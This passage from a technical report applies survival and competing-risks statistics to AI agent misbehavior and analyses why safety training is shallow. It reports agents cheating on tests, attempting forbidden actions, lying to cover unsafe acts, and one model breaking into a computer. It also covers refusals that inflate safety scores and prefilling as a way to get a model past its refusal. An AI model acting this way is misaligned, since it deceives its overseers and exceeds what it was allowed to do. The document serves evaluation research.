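In the experiments, coverage came much closer to 90% than the formula requires. In the main test, Llama 3.2 1B completed the second half of each of the 99,442 sentences in RealToxicityPrompts, and an automatic classifier labeled about 30 million completions as toxic or not. The optimized method's coverage stayed near 90% at every budget, and its bounds became higher, and so more useful, as the budget grew. Uncalibrated predictions were too cautious on these data but fell short of 90% coverage on simulated data. A simpler scheme that set budgets without using the prompts gave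 invalid bounds when the budget was small, because few prompts received enough responses to test a high prediction.

The guarantee doesn't require repeated responses to the same prompt to be independent. T is still well defined if an attacker revises the request after each refusal or the model sees its earlier answers. But the prompts must be independent draws from the same distribution as future prompts, and the same kind of attacker must be used on both. The tester also can't extend a prompt's budget when its first responses look borderline, because the stopping point would then depend on the outcome, as it does when users interrupt agents that are acting suspiciously.

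The guarantee also doesn't apply to each group of prompts separately. If the bounds held for all of the easiest 80% of prompts but only half of the rest, overall coverage would still be 90%. Selecting the prompts with the highest bounds and treating them as safe therefore gives no assurance that 90% of those bounds are correct. The labels are another weakness, because the bounds describe when the classifier first flags a problem, which may not be when a person would.

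### Bounds when stopped runs may be riskier

When people or filters have already decided which runs to stop, the tester can still calculate how much the answer depends on what those runs would have done. Suppose n runs start, d of them fail by step L, c of them stop early without a failure, and the rest reach L safely. If p is the chance that a stopped run would have failed by L, then

Failure probability by L = (d + c × p) / n

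In the Kaplan–Meier example, three of the ten runs failed by step 6 and two stopped early. The probability of failure by step 6 is 30% if neither stopped run would have failed and 50% if both would have. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of 33% corresponds to giving each stopped run a 1/6 chance of failing by step 6 had it continued, the same as the runs that did continue. If that chance were three times as high, the probability would be 40%.

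Baumann and colleagues made a worst-case calculation of this kind for sessions that users abandoned before the logging tool captured them. The captured sessions had an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. If uncaptured sessions made up 10% of the total and all deserved a rating of zero, the true average would be 65.9. It would be 58.6 at 20% and 51.2 at 30%.

Worst-case bounds are often too wide to support a decision. Suppose 1,000 runs have a limit of 50 steps, 20 misbehave, users end 200 early, and 780 reach the limit safely. The probability of misbehavior within 50 steps is anywhere from 2% to 22%, depending on how many of the stopped runs would have misbehaved. The operator can learn more by calculating how risky the stopped runs would have to be to change a decision. If the operator can accept a rate of 5%, more than 15% of the stopped runs would have to misbehave, since (20 +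 200 × 0.15)/1,000 = 5%. The runs that continued misbehaved at a rate of 20/800, or 2.5%, so the stopped runs would have to be more than six times as risky. That is quite possible if users stopped them out of suspicion, but less likely if most were stopped for being slow.

The tester can replace this guess with a measurement by resuming a random sample of the stopped runs in an isolated copy of the environment, without interruptions. If 6 of 100 resumed runs misbehave before step 50, the 95% interval for p is about 2% to 13%. Even at the upper end, the overall rate would be about 4.5%, although this leaves out the sampling error in the 20 observed failures. Resuming a run requires its saved state from when it stopped, so the tester has to set up state saving before the runs begin.

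## Other ways a run can end

An agent can no longer misbehave in a run once it has finished its task and shut down, refused the task, or given up because it can't do it. These endings are competing risks. They differ from a user stopping the run, because in that case the agent might have misbehaved later if the run had continued. A tester who treats competing risks as censoring will overestimate how many runs go wrong, because Kaplan–Meier assigns censored runs the same future risk as the runs that continue.

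Giving up is different from reaching the step limit, which only censors the run. Bouke audited 102 agent evaluations and found that 79 didn't distinguish running out of budget from failing. The published results of those 79 therefore don't show how many runs were still at risk at each step.

A refusal is a competing risk only if it ends the run; otherwise the run stays in the risk set. In the tests by Asif and colleagues, some agents refused at first but complied when the user persisted. Bouke cites HopRefusalBench, a test of search agents in which further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals.

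### Cause-specific hazard and cumulative incidence

Let T now be the step at which the first event of any kind occurs, and let J be its type, such as misbehavior, completion or refusal. The cause-specific hazard of type k is the probability that an event of that type occurs at step t, given that no event has occurred before:

h_k(t) = P(T = t, J = k | T ≥ t)

Let S(t) be the probability that no event of any kind has occurred through step t, with S(0) = 1. The cumulative incidence of type k is the probability that the run has had an event of that type by step t:

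F_k(t) = S(0) × h_k(1) + S(1) × h_k(2) + … + S(t − 1) × h_k(t)

Each term multiplies the chance that a run is still going by the chance that the event then occurs.

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of misbehaving and an 8% chance of finishing. Of 1,000 runs, 20 misbehave and 80 finish at step 1. Of the remaining 900, 18 misbehave and 72 finish at step 2. At every step, misbehavior accounts for one in five of the runs that leave the risk set, so 20% of runs eventually misbehave.

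| By step | Misbehaved | Finished safely | Still running | Kaplan–Meier estimate with completions censored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0% | 52.1% | 34.9% | 18.3% |
| 20 | 17.6% | 70.3% | 12.2% | 33.2% |
| 50 | 19.9% | 79.6% | 0.5% | 63.6% |

The last column shows how many runs would misbehave if the agent could never finish and its hazard stayed at 2%. That might interest someone planning to give the agent an endless task, but it doesn't describe these runs.

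The Aalen–Johansen estimator, which Odd Aalen and Søren Johansen published in 1978, estimates cumulative incidence even when some runs are censored. At each step, it divides the number of events of type k by the number of runs at risk, then multiplies the result by the estimated share of runs still going just before that step. It then adds up these products across steps.

In the earlier ten-run Kaplan–Meier example, two runs fail at step 2, the tester stops two others after step 3, and one fails at step 5. If the two stopped runs had instead finished the task at step 3, the failures at step 2 would still add 1 × 2/10 = 0.2 to the estimated share of runs that fail. The completions would then reduce the share still going from 0.8 to 0.8 × 6/8 = 0.6, so the failure at step 5 would add 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1. The total would be 30%, the same as the raw share of failed runs. If one of the two finishes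 at step 3 and the tester stops the other right after that step, the estimate is 0.2 + 0.7 × 1/6, or 31.7%. If the tester stops both, the estimate is 33%, as before.

### How large the error can be

The error depends on both how often and when the other endings occur. *Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives the example of 100 patients, of whom 30 relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If all the deaths come first, the 30 relapses occur among the 60 remaining patients, and Kaplan–Meier gives a relapse risk of 50%. If all the relapses come first, it gives the correct 30%. The error for agents should therefore be largest when most runs finish quickly and misbehavior comes late.

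In six medical datasets, Espuny-Pujol found that Kaplan–Meier estimates were off by 0.4 to 14.6 percentage points. The largest error was for patients with a blood condition that can turn into cancer. Over 25 years, 24.1% of them developed the cancer and 60.2% died without it, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of cancer risk was 38.6%. Two other datasets had errors of 0.4 and 7.7 points, although competing events made up about 40% of events in both.

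Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett (2025), in *Competing Risks*, prove that, among cases in which the event of interest would otherwise have occurred by a given time, the probability that a competing event comes first equals the relative error at that time. In the agent example, the relative error at step 50 is (63.6 − 19.9)/63.6, or 69%, so 69% of the runs that would have misbehaved within 50 steps finish before they do. They also cite a review of 100 medical publications, nearly half of which used Kaplan–Meier even though competing risks were present. A third of those overestimated the risk by more than 10%.

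In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks. They sorted the steps into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", and estimated the probability of moving from each level to the others. From these probabilities they concluded that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised, although only 186 of the runs (52%) contained one.

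Their model has no state for finishing the task, so a violation is the only possible ending. An agent at the level just below a violation has an estimated 7% chance of committing one at each step, and otherwise stays at that level. If it also had a 14% chance of finishing at each step, its chance of ever committing a violation from there would be 7/21, or a third.

Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents finish their tasks and stop, and they recommend forecasts over a limited number of steps. However, those forecasts also assume that no run finishes within those steps. Because the runs averaged only 8.3 steps, even a five-step forecast may be too high.

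### Questions about causes and forecasts of incidents

The discrete-time regression described earlier can estimate how a prompt or model changes the cause-specific hazard of misbehavior. The outcome is coded 1 only for misbehavior, and 0 for any other ending. Finished runs should be left out of later rows because the hazard concerns only runs that are still going. Calculating the probability of misbehavior also requires the hazards of the other endings.

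The Fine–Gray model, published in 1999, uses a different risk set. Its subdistribution hazard is the probability of misbehaving at step t among all runs that haven't misbehaved before, including those that have already finished:

h*_k(t) = P(T = t, J = k | T ≥ t, or T < t and J ≠ k)

In the example with 1,000 runs, about 7.7 of the 387 runs still going at step 10 misbehave at that step, so the cause-specific hazard is 2%. The denominator of the subdistribution hazard also includes the 490 runs that have already finished safely, which makes it 7.7/877, or 0.9%. The subdistribution hazard decreases as the run goes on, even though the agent's behavior doesn't change.

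*Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025), which concerns predictions for comatose patients after cardiac arrest, calls this condition "unnatural", since it keeps people at risk of an event they can no longer have. The advantage is that the subdistribution hazard determines the cumulative incidence by itself:

1 − F_k(t) = (1 − h*_k(1)) × (1 − h*_k(2)) × … × (1 − h*_k(t))

If a characteristic raises the subdistribution hazard at every step, it therefore raises the share of runs with an incident.

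A developer who wants to know whether a new system prompt makes an agent less inclined to misbehave should compare cause-specific hazards. An operator who wants to forecast how many of next month's 10,000 runs will contain an incident needs the cumulative incidence. The operator can get it from the Aalen–Johansen estimator, from a Fine–Gray model, or by combining the cause-specific hazards of all the ways a run can end.

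If the hazards are constant, the operator can also calculate a maximum run length. The cumulative incidence of misbehavior by step K is (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K], where e is the hazard of misbehavior and h is the total hazard of all endings. Bouke solves this for the largest K that keeps the risk at or below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 10%, the agent with hazards of 2% and 8% can run for at most six steps. With a tolerance of 20% or more, it can run for any length, because the cumulative incidence never exceeds 20%.

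Forecasts for individual runs should also be checked against the Aalen–Johansen estimate for the whole population, which their average should match. In *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks*, Alberge, Haugomat and colleagues (2026) found that the average predictions of several recent models often deviated from this estimate, and they developed methods to correct this.

### Comparing fast, slow and cautious agents

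A slower agent with the same 2% hazard of misbehavior but only a 4% chance of finishing at each step would misbehave in 2/6, or a third, of its runs, compared with 20% for the faster agent. Kaplan–Meier with completions censored estimates a 64% chance of misbehavior by step 50 for both agents, which hides the difference in the number of incidents. A Fine–Gray analysis detects the difference, but could mislead a reader into thinking that the slower agent is more likely to misbehave at each step. The slower agent's subdistribution hazard equals the faster agent's at step 1, but is 1.5 times as high at step 10 and about 2.5 times as high at step 20.

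The extra incidents matter to anyone using the slower agent. Either halving its hazard of misbehavior or doubling its speed would reduce the share of its runs that misbehave to 20%. This assumes that the slower agent's additional steps bring additional chances to misbehave. If it only splits each action into two steps without adding any such chances, its hazard per step should be about 1%, and 20% of its runs would misbehave, the same as for the faster agent.

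Refusal has a similar effect. If an agent with hazards of 2% for misbehavior and 8% for completion also refuses at 10% of steps, it misbehaves in 2/20, or 10%, of its runs. Klippert, Friedrich and Pauly (2026) give a medical parallel in *A Guide to Estimating Conditional Average Treatment Effects in Competing Risks Settings*. A cancer treatment that causes more deaths from heart disease will reduce deaths from cancer, even if it does nothing against the cancer. A developer may be glad to halve the number of incidents through refusals, but the agent is no safer on the tasks it still attempts.

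Bouke gives an example from ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks have tests that contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing GPT-5 to flag a task for a human reduced cheating from 54% to 9%. If flagging only ended runs before GPT-5 cheated, and the hazard of cheating stayed the same, GPT-5 would have had to be about nine times as likely to flag the task as to cheat at each attempt, assuming constant hazards and no step limit. The option to flag may also have lowered the hazard of cheating. The benchmark didn't record flags as a separate outcome, so we can't tell from its results how much each effect contributed.

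The test environment also affects how runs end. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task but couldn't because of a misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. Bouke points out that the recorded hazard of stopping in that run is zero despite these attempts. Bouke similarly splits the hazard of overstepping into the probability that the agent attempts a forbidden action and the probability that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs but succeeded in 41%.

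### Studies that record several endings

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, tested 13 models on 716 coding tasks with hidden dangers, such as malicious instructions in a project file. They classified runs by whether the agent did harm and why the run ended:

| Reason for ending | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | Safe completion | Harmful completion |
| Agent refused | Safe refusal, or "incapable" if a safe way to do the task existed | Late refusal |
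| Agent failed | Incapable | Accidental harm |

The main harm rate leaves out the incapable runs, so that models get no credit for failing to act. The researchers also repeated 100 of the tasks with two other harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). The share of incapable runs rose from 11.3% with the original harness to 22.1% and 20.9% with the others. The harm rate among the remaining runs barely changed, from 70.5% to about 68%, but the harm rate across all runs fell from about 62% to about 53%. Someone comparing only the rates across all runs could have concluded that the new harnesses made the models safer.

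Leaving out incapable runs creates a different bias. Suppose an agent does harm in 25 of 100 runs and gets stuck in 40, and the two are unrelated. The 10 stuck runs with harm still count as harmful, but the other 30 stuck runs drop out, so the reported rate is 25/70, or 36%, instead of 25%. An agent that gets stuck more often would therefore look more harmful, even if it did harm in the same share of its runs.

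*BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu and colleagues, 2026) divides the endings differently, into safe completion, deferral to the user, and unsafe runs. It gives agents ordinary office requests that could lead to harm, such as scheduling a meeting about an employee's resignation without revealing it on a shared calendar. A deferral counts only if no unsafe act came before it. The main score counts both safe completions and deferrals as successes, so an agent that always deferred would get a perfect score.

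*V³AST-Bench* (2026) distinguishes between completing a task safely, leaving a feasible task unfinished, and stopping when no safe completion was available. It doesn't determine why a feasible task was left unfinished, so excessive caution and lack of ability can look the same. *AgentS4D* (2026) scores completion and safety separately, so finishing the task can't offset an unsafe act.

None of these studies estimates cumulative incidence by step, and no published study of agents appears to. Of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit, 87 recorded forbidden effects or violations of the task's specification, and 26 treated safe stopping as a full outcome. Only 20 did both, and none released all the data needed for the estimate. A study of reasoning effort came closest. It released 840 runs and distinguished attempted from successful violations, but it had no category for stopping. Bouke tried the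 proposed estimator only on a small local model, to check that the code worked.

The marshmallow study by Bogdanov and colleagues didn't need such an estimate, because the only way to end a run before the last step was to take the reward. For benchmarks like SABER, the estimate would only require publishing the step at which each run ended and the step of the first harmful act.

### When one kind of misbehavior leads to another

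A tester can treat unsafe, deceptive and off-task acts as separate event types, each with its own cause-specific hazard. If an act fits two types, such as a lie that persuades a colleague to send a password, the tester can count the combination as a separate type. This works well for studying which kind of misbehavior comes first. But a run usually continues after an unsafe act, and an agent that has just deleted the wrong files may have a new reason to lie.

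Suppose that at each step, an agent that hasn't misbehaved has a 2% chance of an unsafe act, 1% of a deceptive act, 1% of an off-task act and 6% of finishing. An unsafe act then comes first in 20% of runs, a deceptive act in 10% and an off-task act in 10%, while the other 60% finish without misbehavior. After an unsafe act, suppose the agent has a 10% chance per step of lying about it and a 10% chance of finishing without lying. It then lies in half of the runs in which an unsafe act came first. If deceptive and off-task acts lead to no further misbehavior, 20% of runs contain deception, twice the share in which it came first.

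The two figures can move in opposite directions. If a developer cuts the hazard of unsafe acts from 2% to 1%, the share of runs in which deception comes first rises from 10% to 11%, because fewer runs have an unsafe act first. But the total share of runs with deception falls from 20% to 17%, because the agent has fewer unsafe acts to cover up.

A multi-state model handles such sequences. Its states might be "no misbehavior", "unsafe act", "deception" and "finished", and each move between states has its own hazard. The risk set for a move contains only the runs in the state where the move starts, as with concealment after an overreach. An analysis of first events is enough if nothing after the first event matters, but a multi-state model is necessary if the first event changes the risk of the next or if the tester wants to count recoveries. Bouke describes an Anthropic research model that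 broke into a computer and stopped its attack after realizing that the machine had nothing to do with its exercise. An analysis of first events would record the break-in but not the decision to stop.

*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probabilities of such moves from records of agents' behavior and excludes impossible ones. For example, a self-driving car that has crashed can't then reach its destination. Multi-state models often assume that the next move depends only on the current state. That assumption was only roughly true in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data, where the current state alone predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, and adding the previous state raised this to 81.6%.

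### What a refused run would have done

Suppose a developer updates an agent with hazards of 2% for misbehavior and 8% for completion, and the new version also refuses at 10% of steps. *tteICE* (2026), which describes software for clinical trials, lists several ways to handle an event that interrupts the course of interest. Three of them give different verdicts on the update:

| Question | Old version | New version |
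|---|---|---|
| How many runs end in misbehavior or refusal? | 20% | 60% |
| How many runs contain misbehavior before any refusal? | 20% | 10% |
| How many runs would contain misbehavior if the agent never refused? | 20% | 20%, if refusal is unrelated to the risk of misbehavior |

We can answer the first two questions directly from the data, but answering the third requires an assumption that we can't confirm from the data. Suppose an agent refuses 200 of 1,000 tasks. It may have refused them because they put it under pressure to break a rule, and it might have misbehaved in 180 of them if it had attempted them. Or it may have refused at random, or refused tasks it would have handled with particular care. The logs could be identical in all three cases, since each run shows only the event that came first. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (2026) makes the general point that when endings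 may share unobserved causes, the joint distribution of their times usually can't be determined from data on first events.

If a user interrupted a run, the tester can restore it and let the agent carry on. If the agent chose to stop by refusing, the tester can restore the run at the step before the refusal and continue it many times. If the agent often refuses from that point but often misbehaves when it doesn't, and both are rare elsewhere, refusal and misbehavior probably share a cause. Censoring the refusals would then underestimate the risk of misbehavior in the absence of refusals. But the continuations show misbehavior only when the agent happened not to refuse, so they don't show what it would have done had it been kept from refusing in the others. The tester could force the agent past a refusal by deleting it and writing the start of a compliant reply, but an agent that has apparently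 already agreed may behave differently from one that was about to refuse.

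## Why safety training concentrates on the first tokens

One argument for expecting late failures is that safety training penalizes them too little. This assumes that safety training changes the start of a response much more than the rest. The evidence supports this assumption for chat models released in 2023 and 2024, but in some newer models, safety training made changes throughout the response or mostly around a later decision.

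A developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and then trains it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it writes its own responses, a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses fixed pairs of responses and makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

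### The original evidence

In June 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared two base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their safety-trained chat versions. At each position in a response, they measured how much the two versions' predictions for the next token differed, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the trained model gives token v a probability of P(v) and the base model gives it Q(v), the divergence is

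D(P ‖ Q) = the sum of P(v) × ln[P(v)/Q(v)] over all tokens v

The divergence is zero if the predictions are identical. Suppose a base model starts its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" 10% of the time and "Sure" 90% of the time, while the trained model starts with "Sorry" 95% of the time and "Sure" 5%. The divergence at the first token is 2.0. If the two models split 60 to 40 and 62 to 38 between two words at a later position, the divergence is only about 0.001.

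The researchers took 330 harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards. At every position in each answer, they gave both models the request and the answer up to that point, then compared the models' predictions for the next token. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later.

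Because the text was harmful, a low divergence at later positions means that the trained model continued a harmful answer much as the base model would. A low divergence late in a refusal would be harmless, since both models would be finishing the refusal.

In another experiment, Qi and colleagues started the base models' responses with a few words of refusal and let the models continue. The table gives the share of responses that were harmful:

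| Opening words | Llama-2-7B, base | Gemma-7B, base |
|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without any supplied words, the chat versions gave harmful responses 0% and 2.1% of the time. Five words of refusal made the base models about as safe on this test as their trained versions. Training could therefore achieve nearly all of its measured benefit by changing only the opening of a response. Llama's chat model began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma's began 96.7% with "I am unable". Such models are vulnerable to any attack that gets them past the opening refusal.

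### Tests on newer models

Llama 3.1 8B shows a similar pattern, but its later positions also changed noticeably. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that several models from 2024 and 2025, including gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, also seldom return to refusing once a harmful answer is well under way.

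The order of training examples can affect how far into a response the effect of safety training extends. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) started with versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 whose built-in safeguards others had removed. They trained some copies with standard DPO and others in three stages, from easy examples to hard ones. They report that staged training extended the effect beyond the first few tokens and made the gap between the log-probabilities of safe and unsafe responses about 2.5 times as large as with standard DPO.

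Both versions used the same data, so DPO doesn't inevitably produce a shallow result. But the staged version also changed the objective. DPO discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, and the staged version replaced that reference after each stage. This let the model move further from its starting point overall, which may explain some of the difference.

*SAVeR²* (2026) reports a clearer exception in a model that writes out its reasoning before answering and was trained with rewards for safe reasoning. On safety prompts, its divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response. On general prompts, the divergence stayed very low, so the change on safety prompts probably isn't just a new writing style.

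The first token can matter even in models that don't open with a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. Nearly all of their responses to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that eventually refused. While reading the request, the reasoning models had an internal signal associated with refusal that was similar to the one in ordinary chat models from the same families, but the signal dropped sharply at the first token the reasoning models wrote.

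When the researchers forced the response to begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the share of harmful responses on one benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% for the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% for a Qwen-based model. This shows that the first token influences what follows. It doesn't show that safety training had changed that token most, because the study compared reasoning models with chat models and didn't measure the effect of safety training by position.

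### Early changes without safety training

Training that has nothing to do with safety can also change the start of a response most. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models' predictions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. It measured the difference with a symmetric relative of KL divergence, on solutions the trained models had written. Predictions were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions for one training method and more than 98% for another. The average change was largest near the start, declined through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team suggests that the early changes affect the choice of approach and the late ones how the model formats and ends its answer.

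Changing the first token may not affect the outcome. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the instruction-trained version of Gemma 4 31B puts nearly all its probability on a single first token, unlike its base model. Forcing any of the other likely first tokens made little difference to how often it solved problems. The comparison doesn't show which stage of training caused this concentration on one token, but a model might just have learned a standard way to begin.

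A comparison between a base model and a chat model therefore measures more than safety training. Bach and colleagues counted tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the trained model did. For harmful requests, the count fell 22%, from 45 at the first few positions to 35 after position 15. For harmless requests, it fell 17%, from 30 to 25. If safety training alone had caused the decline, the count for harmless requests should have fallen little or not at all.

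The concentration may also come from particular words, such as "Sorry" and "Sure", that occur mostly at the start. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. For each common token, it takes the token's average divergence and subtracts the average divergence of all tokens at the positions where that token appeared. If "Sure" averaged 2.0 and appeared at positions that averaged 1.5, the word itself would account for 0.5. The paper used this method to compare a model with and without extra context in its prompt, but it would work equally well for comparing a model before and after safety training.

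### Positions where the harm score is already settled

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, offers a mathematical explanation. The setting is training that gives each complete response a harm score from 0 to 1 and minimizes

λ × average harm + KL divergence from the base model

where λ sets how heavily harm counts. Let h(t) be the expected harm score given the first t tokens. This is the quantity that a tester estimates by resampling to find the point of commitment, with harm as the bad outcome. Before the response begins, h(0) is the average harm, and after the last token, h is the actual score. In between, h(t) is a martingale, which means that its average over the possible next tokens equals its current value. A token can raise or lower the expected harm, but the rises and falls average out to zero.

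Training adjusts the model's parameters θ using the gradient, written ∇, which gives the rate at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The contribution of each position to the gradient of average harm follows in four steps:

1. Average harm is the sum of P(y) × Harm(y) over all possible responses y. Changing the parameters changes only P(y), and ∇P(y) = P(y) × ∇log P(y). The gradient is therefore the average of Harm(y) × ∇log P(y).
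2. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so log P(y) is a sum with one term per position. The contribution of position t is the average of Harm(y) × s(t), where s(t) is the gradient of the log-probability of token t given the earlier tokens. Statisticians call s(t) the score function. It gives the direction in which to move the parameters to make that token more likely.
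3. The value of s(t) doesn't depend on any token after t. Averaging over everything that could follow token t therefore replaces Harm(y) with h(t), and the contribution becomes the average of h(t) × s(t).
4. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so s(t) averages zero over those tokens. If one of two quantities has an average of zero, the average of their product is their covariance.

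The gradient at position t is therefore

G(t) = the average, over all possible earlier texts, of Cov(h(t), s(t))

The harm horizon is the position after which nothing the model writes changes the harm score. Beyond it, h(t) is the same whichever token comes next, so its covariance with anything is zero, which makes G(t) zero.

### A response of four tokens

Suppose a user asks for the name of a poison, and the model responds with four tokens. The first is "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. The second is a comma or an exclamation mark. If the first was "Sorry", the third is always harmless. If the first was "Sure", the third is equally likely to name a real poison or a harmless substance. The fourth is a period or an exclamation mark. The harm score is 1 if the response names a real poison and 0 otherwise, so the average harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

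Young defines the harm information at a position as the average squared change in expected harm there. At position 1, expected harm falls from 0.2 to 0 in the 60% of responses that begin with "Sorry" and rises to 0.5 in the 40% that begin with "Sure", so the harm information is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. At position 3, expected harm moves from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but only in the "Sure" responses, so the harm information is 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.10.

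To calculate the gradient, suppose each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds of the riskier token. When that token has probability p, the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference in expected harm between the two tokens. This gives 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12 at position 1 and 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.5 × 1) = 0.10 at position 3.

| Position | Expected harm after the token | Harm information | Gradient |
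|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 or 1 after "Sure", otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Unchanged | 0 | 0 |

The harm information adds up to 0.16, which is the variance of the harm score, 0.2 × 0.8. Young proves that the sum always equals the variance.

The harm horizon in this example is position 3. Position 4 has no gradient because nothing written there can change the score. Position 2 has no gradient either, even though it comes early. If an 800-token answer stays harmless until token 700 and then either includes a dangerous detail or leaves it out, the gradient reaches token 700. The theorem therefore doesn't show that training ignores positions just because they are late, and it implies shallow alignment only if the first few tokens usually determine the harm score.

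### How well the assumptions fit real training

The experiment with refusal openings suggests that a short opening often doesn't determine whether a base model's response is harmful. Llama's base model gave a harmful response 68.6% of the time with no supplied opening and 14.4% of the time after "I apologize". The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so the variance fell from 0.215 to 0.123, which is still more than half of the original. After "I apologize, but I cannot", the variance was 0.021, or about a tenth of the original. These rates pool 330 requests, so the variance for any single request may be smaller.

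An exact horizon before the end of a response is also unlikely, because language models give almost every token some probability, so a model could follow a refusal with a harmful answer. Young therefore also proves that the squared size of the gradient at position t is at most F × I(t), where I(t) is the harm information and F limits how strongly the token probabilities respond to the parameters. Under this less strict result, positions with little harm information get a weak training signal, but not necessarily zero.

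The horizon also depends on how the grader scores harm. If a response gets a score of 1 as soon as it contains one dangerous step, the rest of the recipe doesn't affect the score. If each of five dangerous steps adds 0.2, the fifth step still changes the score, and the horizon comes at the end of the recipe.

Young's result requires a small λ, in which case the KL divergence at a position is at most proportional to λ² times that position's harm information. But safety training isn't always a small adjustment, as shown by Llama 2, whose rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to zero.

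The four-token example has an exact solution for any λ, if training can change each probability freely. The best distribution multiplies the base probability of each response by e^(−λ × harm) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With λ = 5, the probability of "Sure" falls only from 40% to 25%, but the probability of a real poison after "Sure" falls from 50% to 0.7%. The divergence is 0.05 at position 1 and 0.16 at position 3. Ideal training would change the later token more, because this removes the harm while keeping the harmless answers that begin with "Sure".

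In the main derivation of the divergence, Young also assumes that each position has its own parameters. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use the same parameters at every position, so training that makes a refusal more likely at position 1 can also alter the predictions at position 300. In an appendix, Young accounts for this sharing and concludes that predictions at late positions may change, but that the changes are uncorrelated with harm. Young then predicts that a trained model will be no more likely than its base model to switch back to refusing after a harmful start.

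That prediction doesn't follow from the proof. Once the harm score is settled, no later change can be correlated with it, not even a large increase in refusals. Shared parameters may or may not make refusal more likely at later positions too. Testing this requires measuring how often both models return to refusing, as Young also recommends, because KL divergence can't distinguish more refusals from a change in style. The sustained divergence in *SAVeR²* therefore doesn't show that its model would stop a harmful answer partway through.

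### Later tokens that are already predictable

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an explanation that doesn't involve a harm score. Suppose supervised fine-tuning teaches a base model to write "I cannot fulfill your request". The base model may rarely begin an answer with "I cannot", but it is already likely to write "request" after "I cannot fulfill your", so it has little left to learn at that point.

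A language model gives every possible token a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p. This is 0.95 when p is 5%, and 0.01 when p is 99%. If every token after some position has a probability close to 1, a limited amount of supervised fine-tuning or DPO provably leaves the predictions after that position almost unchanged.

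The probabilities they measured were much lower than that. They used 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and calculated the average probability that two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, assigned to the actual next token. This average rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off at around 0.5. The researchers describe this as support for a "soft" version of their assumption, because ordinary language allows many wordings.

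When a token's probability p is 0.5, however, 1 − p is also 0.5, so the signal from that token is about half as strong as the signal from an unlikely first word. The proof shows that a measure of how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits is at most 2(1 − p). This bound equals 1 when p is 0.5, but the measure is always below 1, so the bound adds no information at that probability.

Late tokens are also more numerous. Five early tokens with a signal of 0.95 each add up to 4.75, and 300 later tokens with a signal of 0.5 each add up to 150. This comparison is rough because gradients point in many directions and partly cancel, but a weaker signal per token doesn't necessarily mean a weaker signal overall. The signal may also vary widely around its average. If half of the later tokens are almost certain and the rest are very unlikely, training will still change the unlikely ones, wherever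 they occur.

### Gradients that weaken with position

Bach and colleagues attribute shallow alignment to token position. They argue that later tokens depend on a longer context, so the gradient becomes diluted as it passes through more complex attention calculations. They add that early tokens influence all later predictions, so parameters that affect early positions receive gradients from many terms of the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

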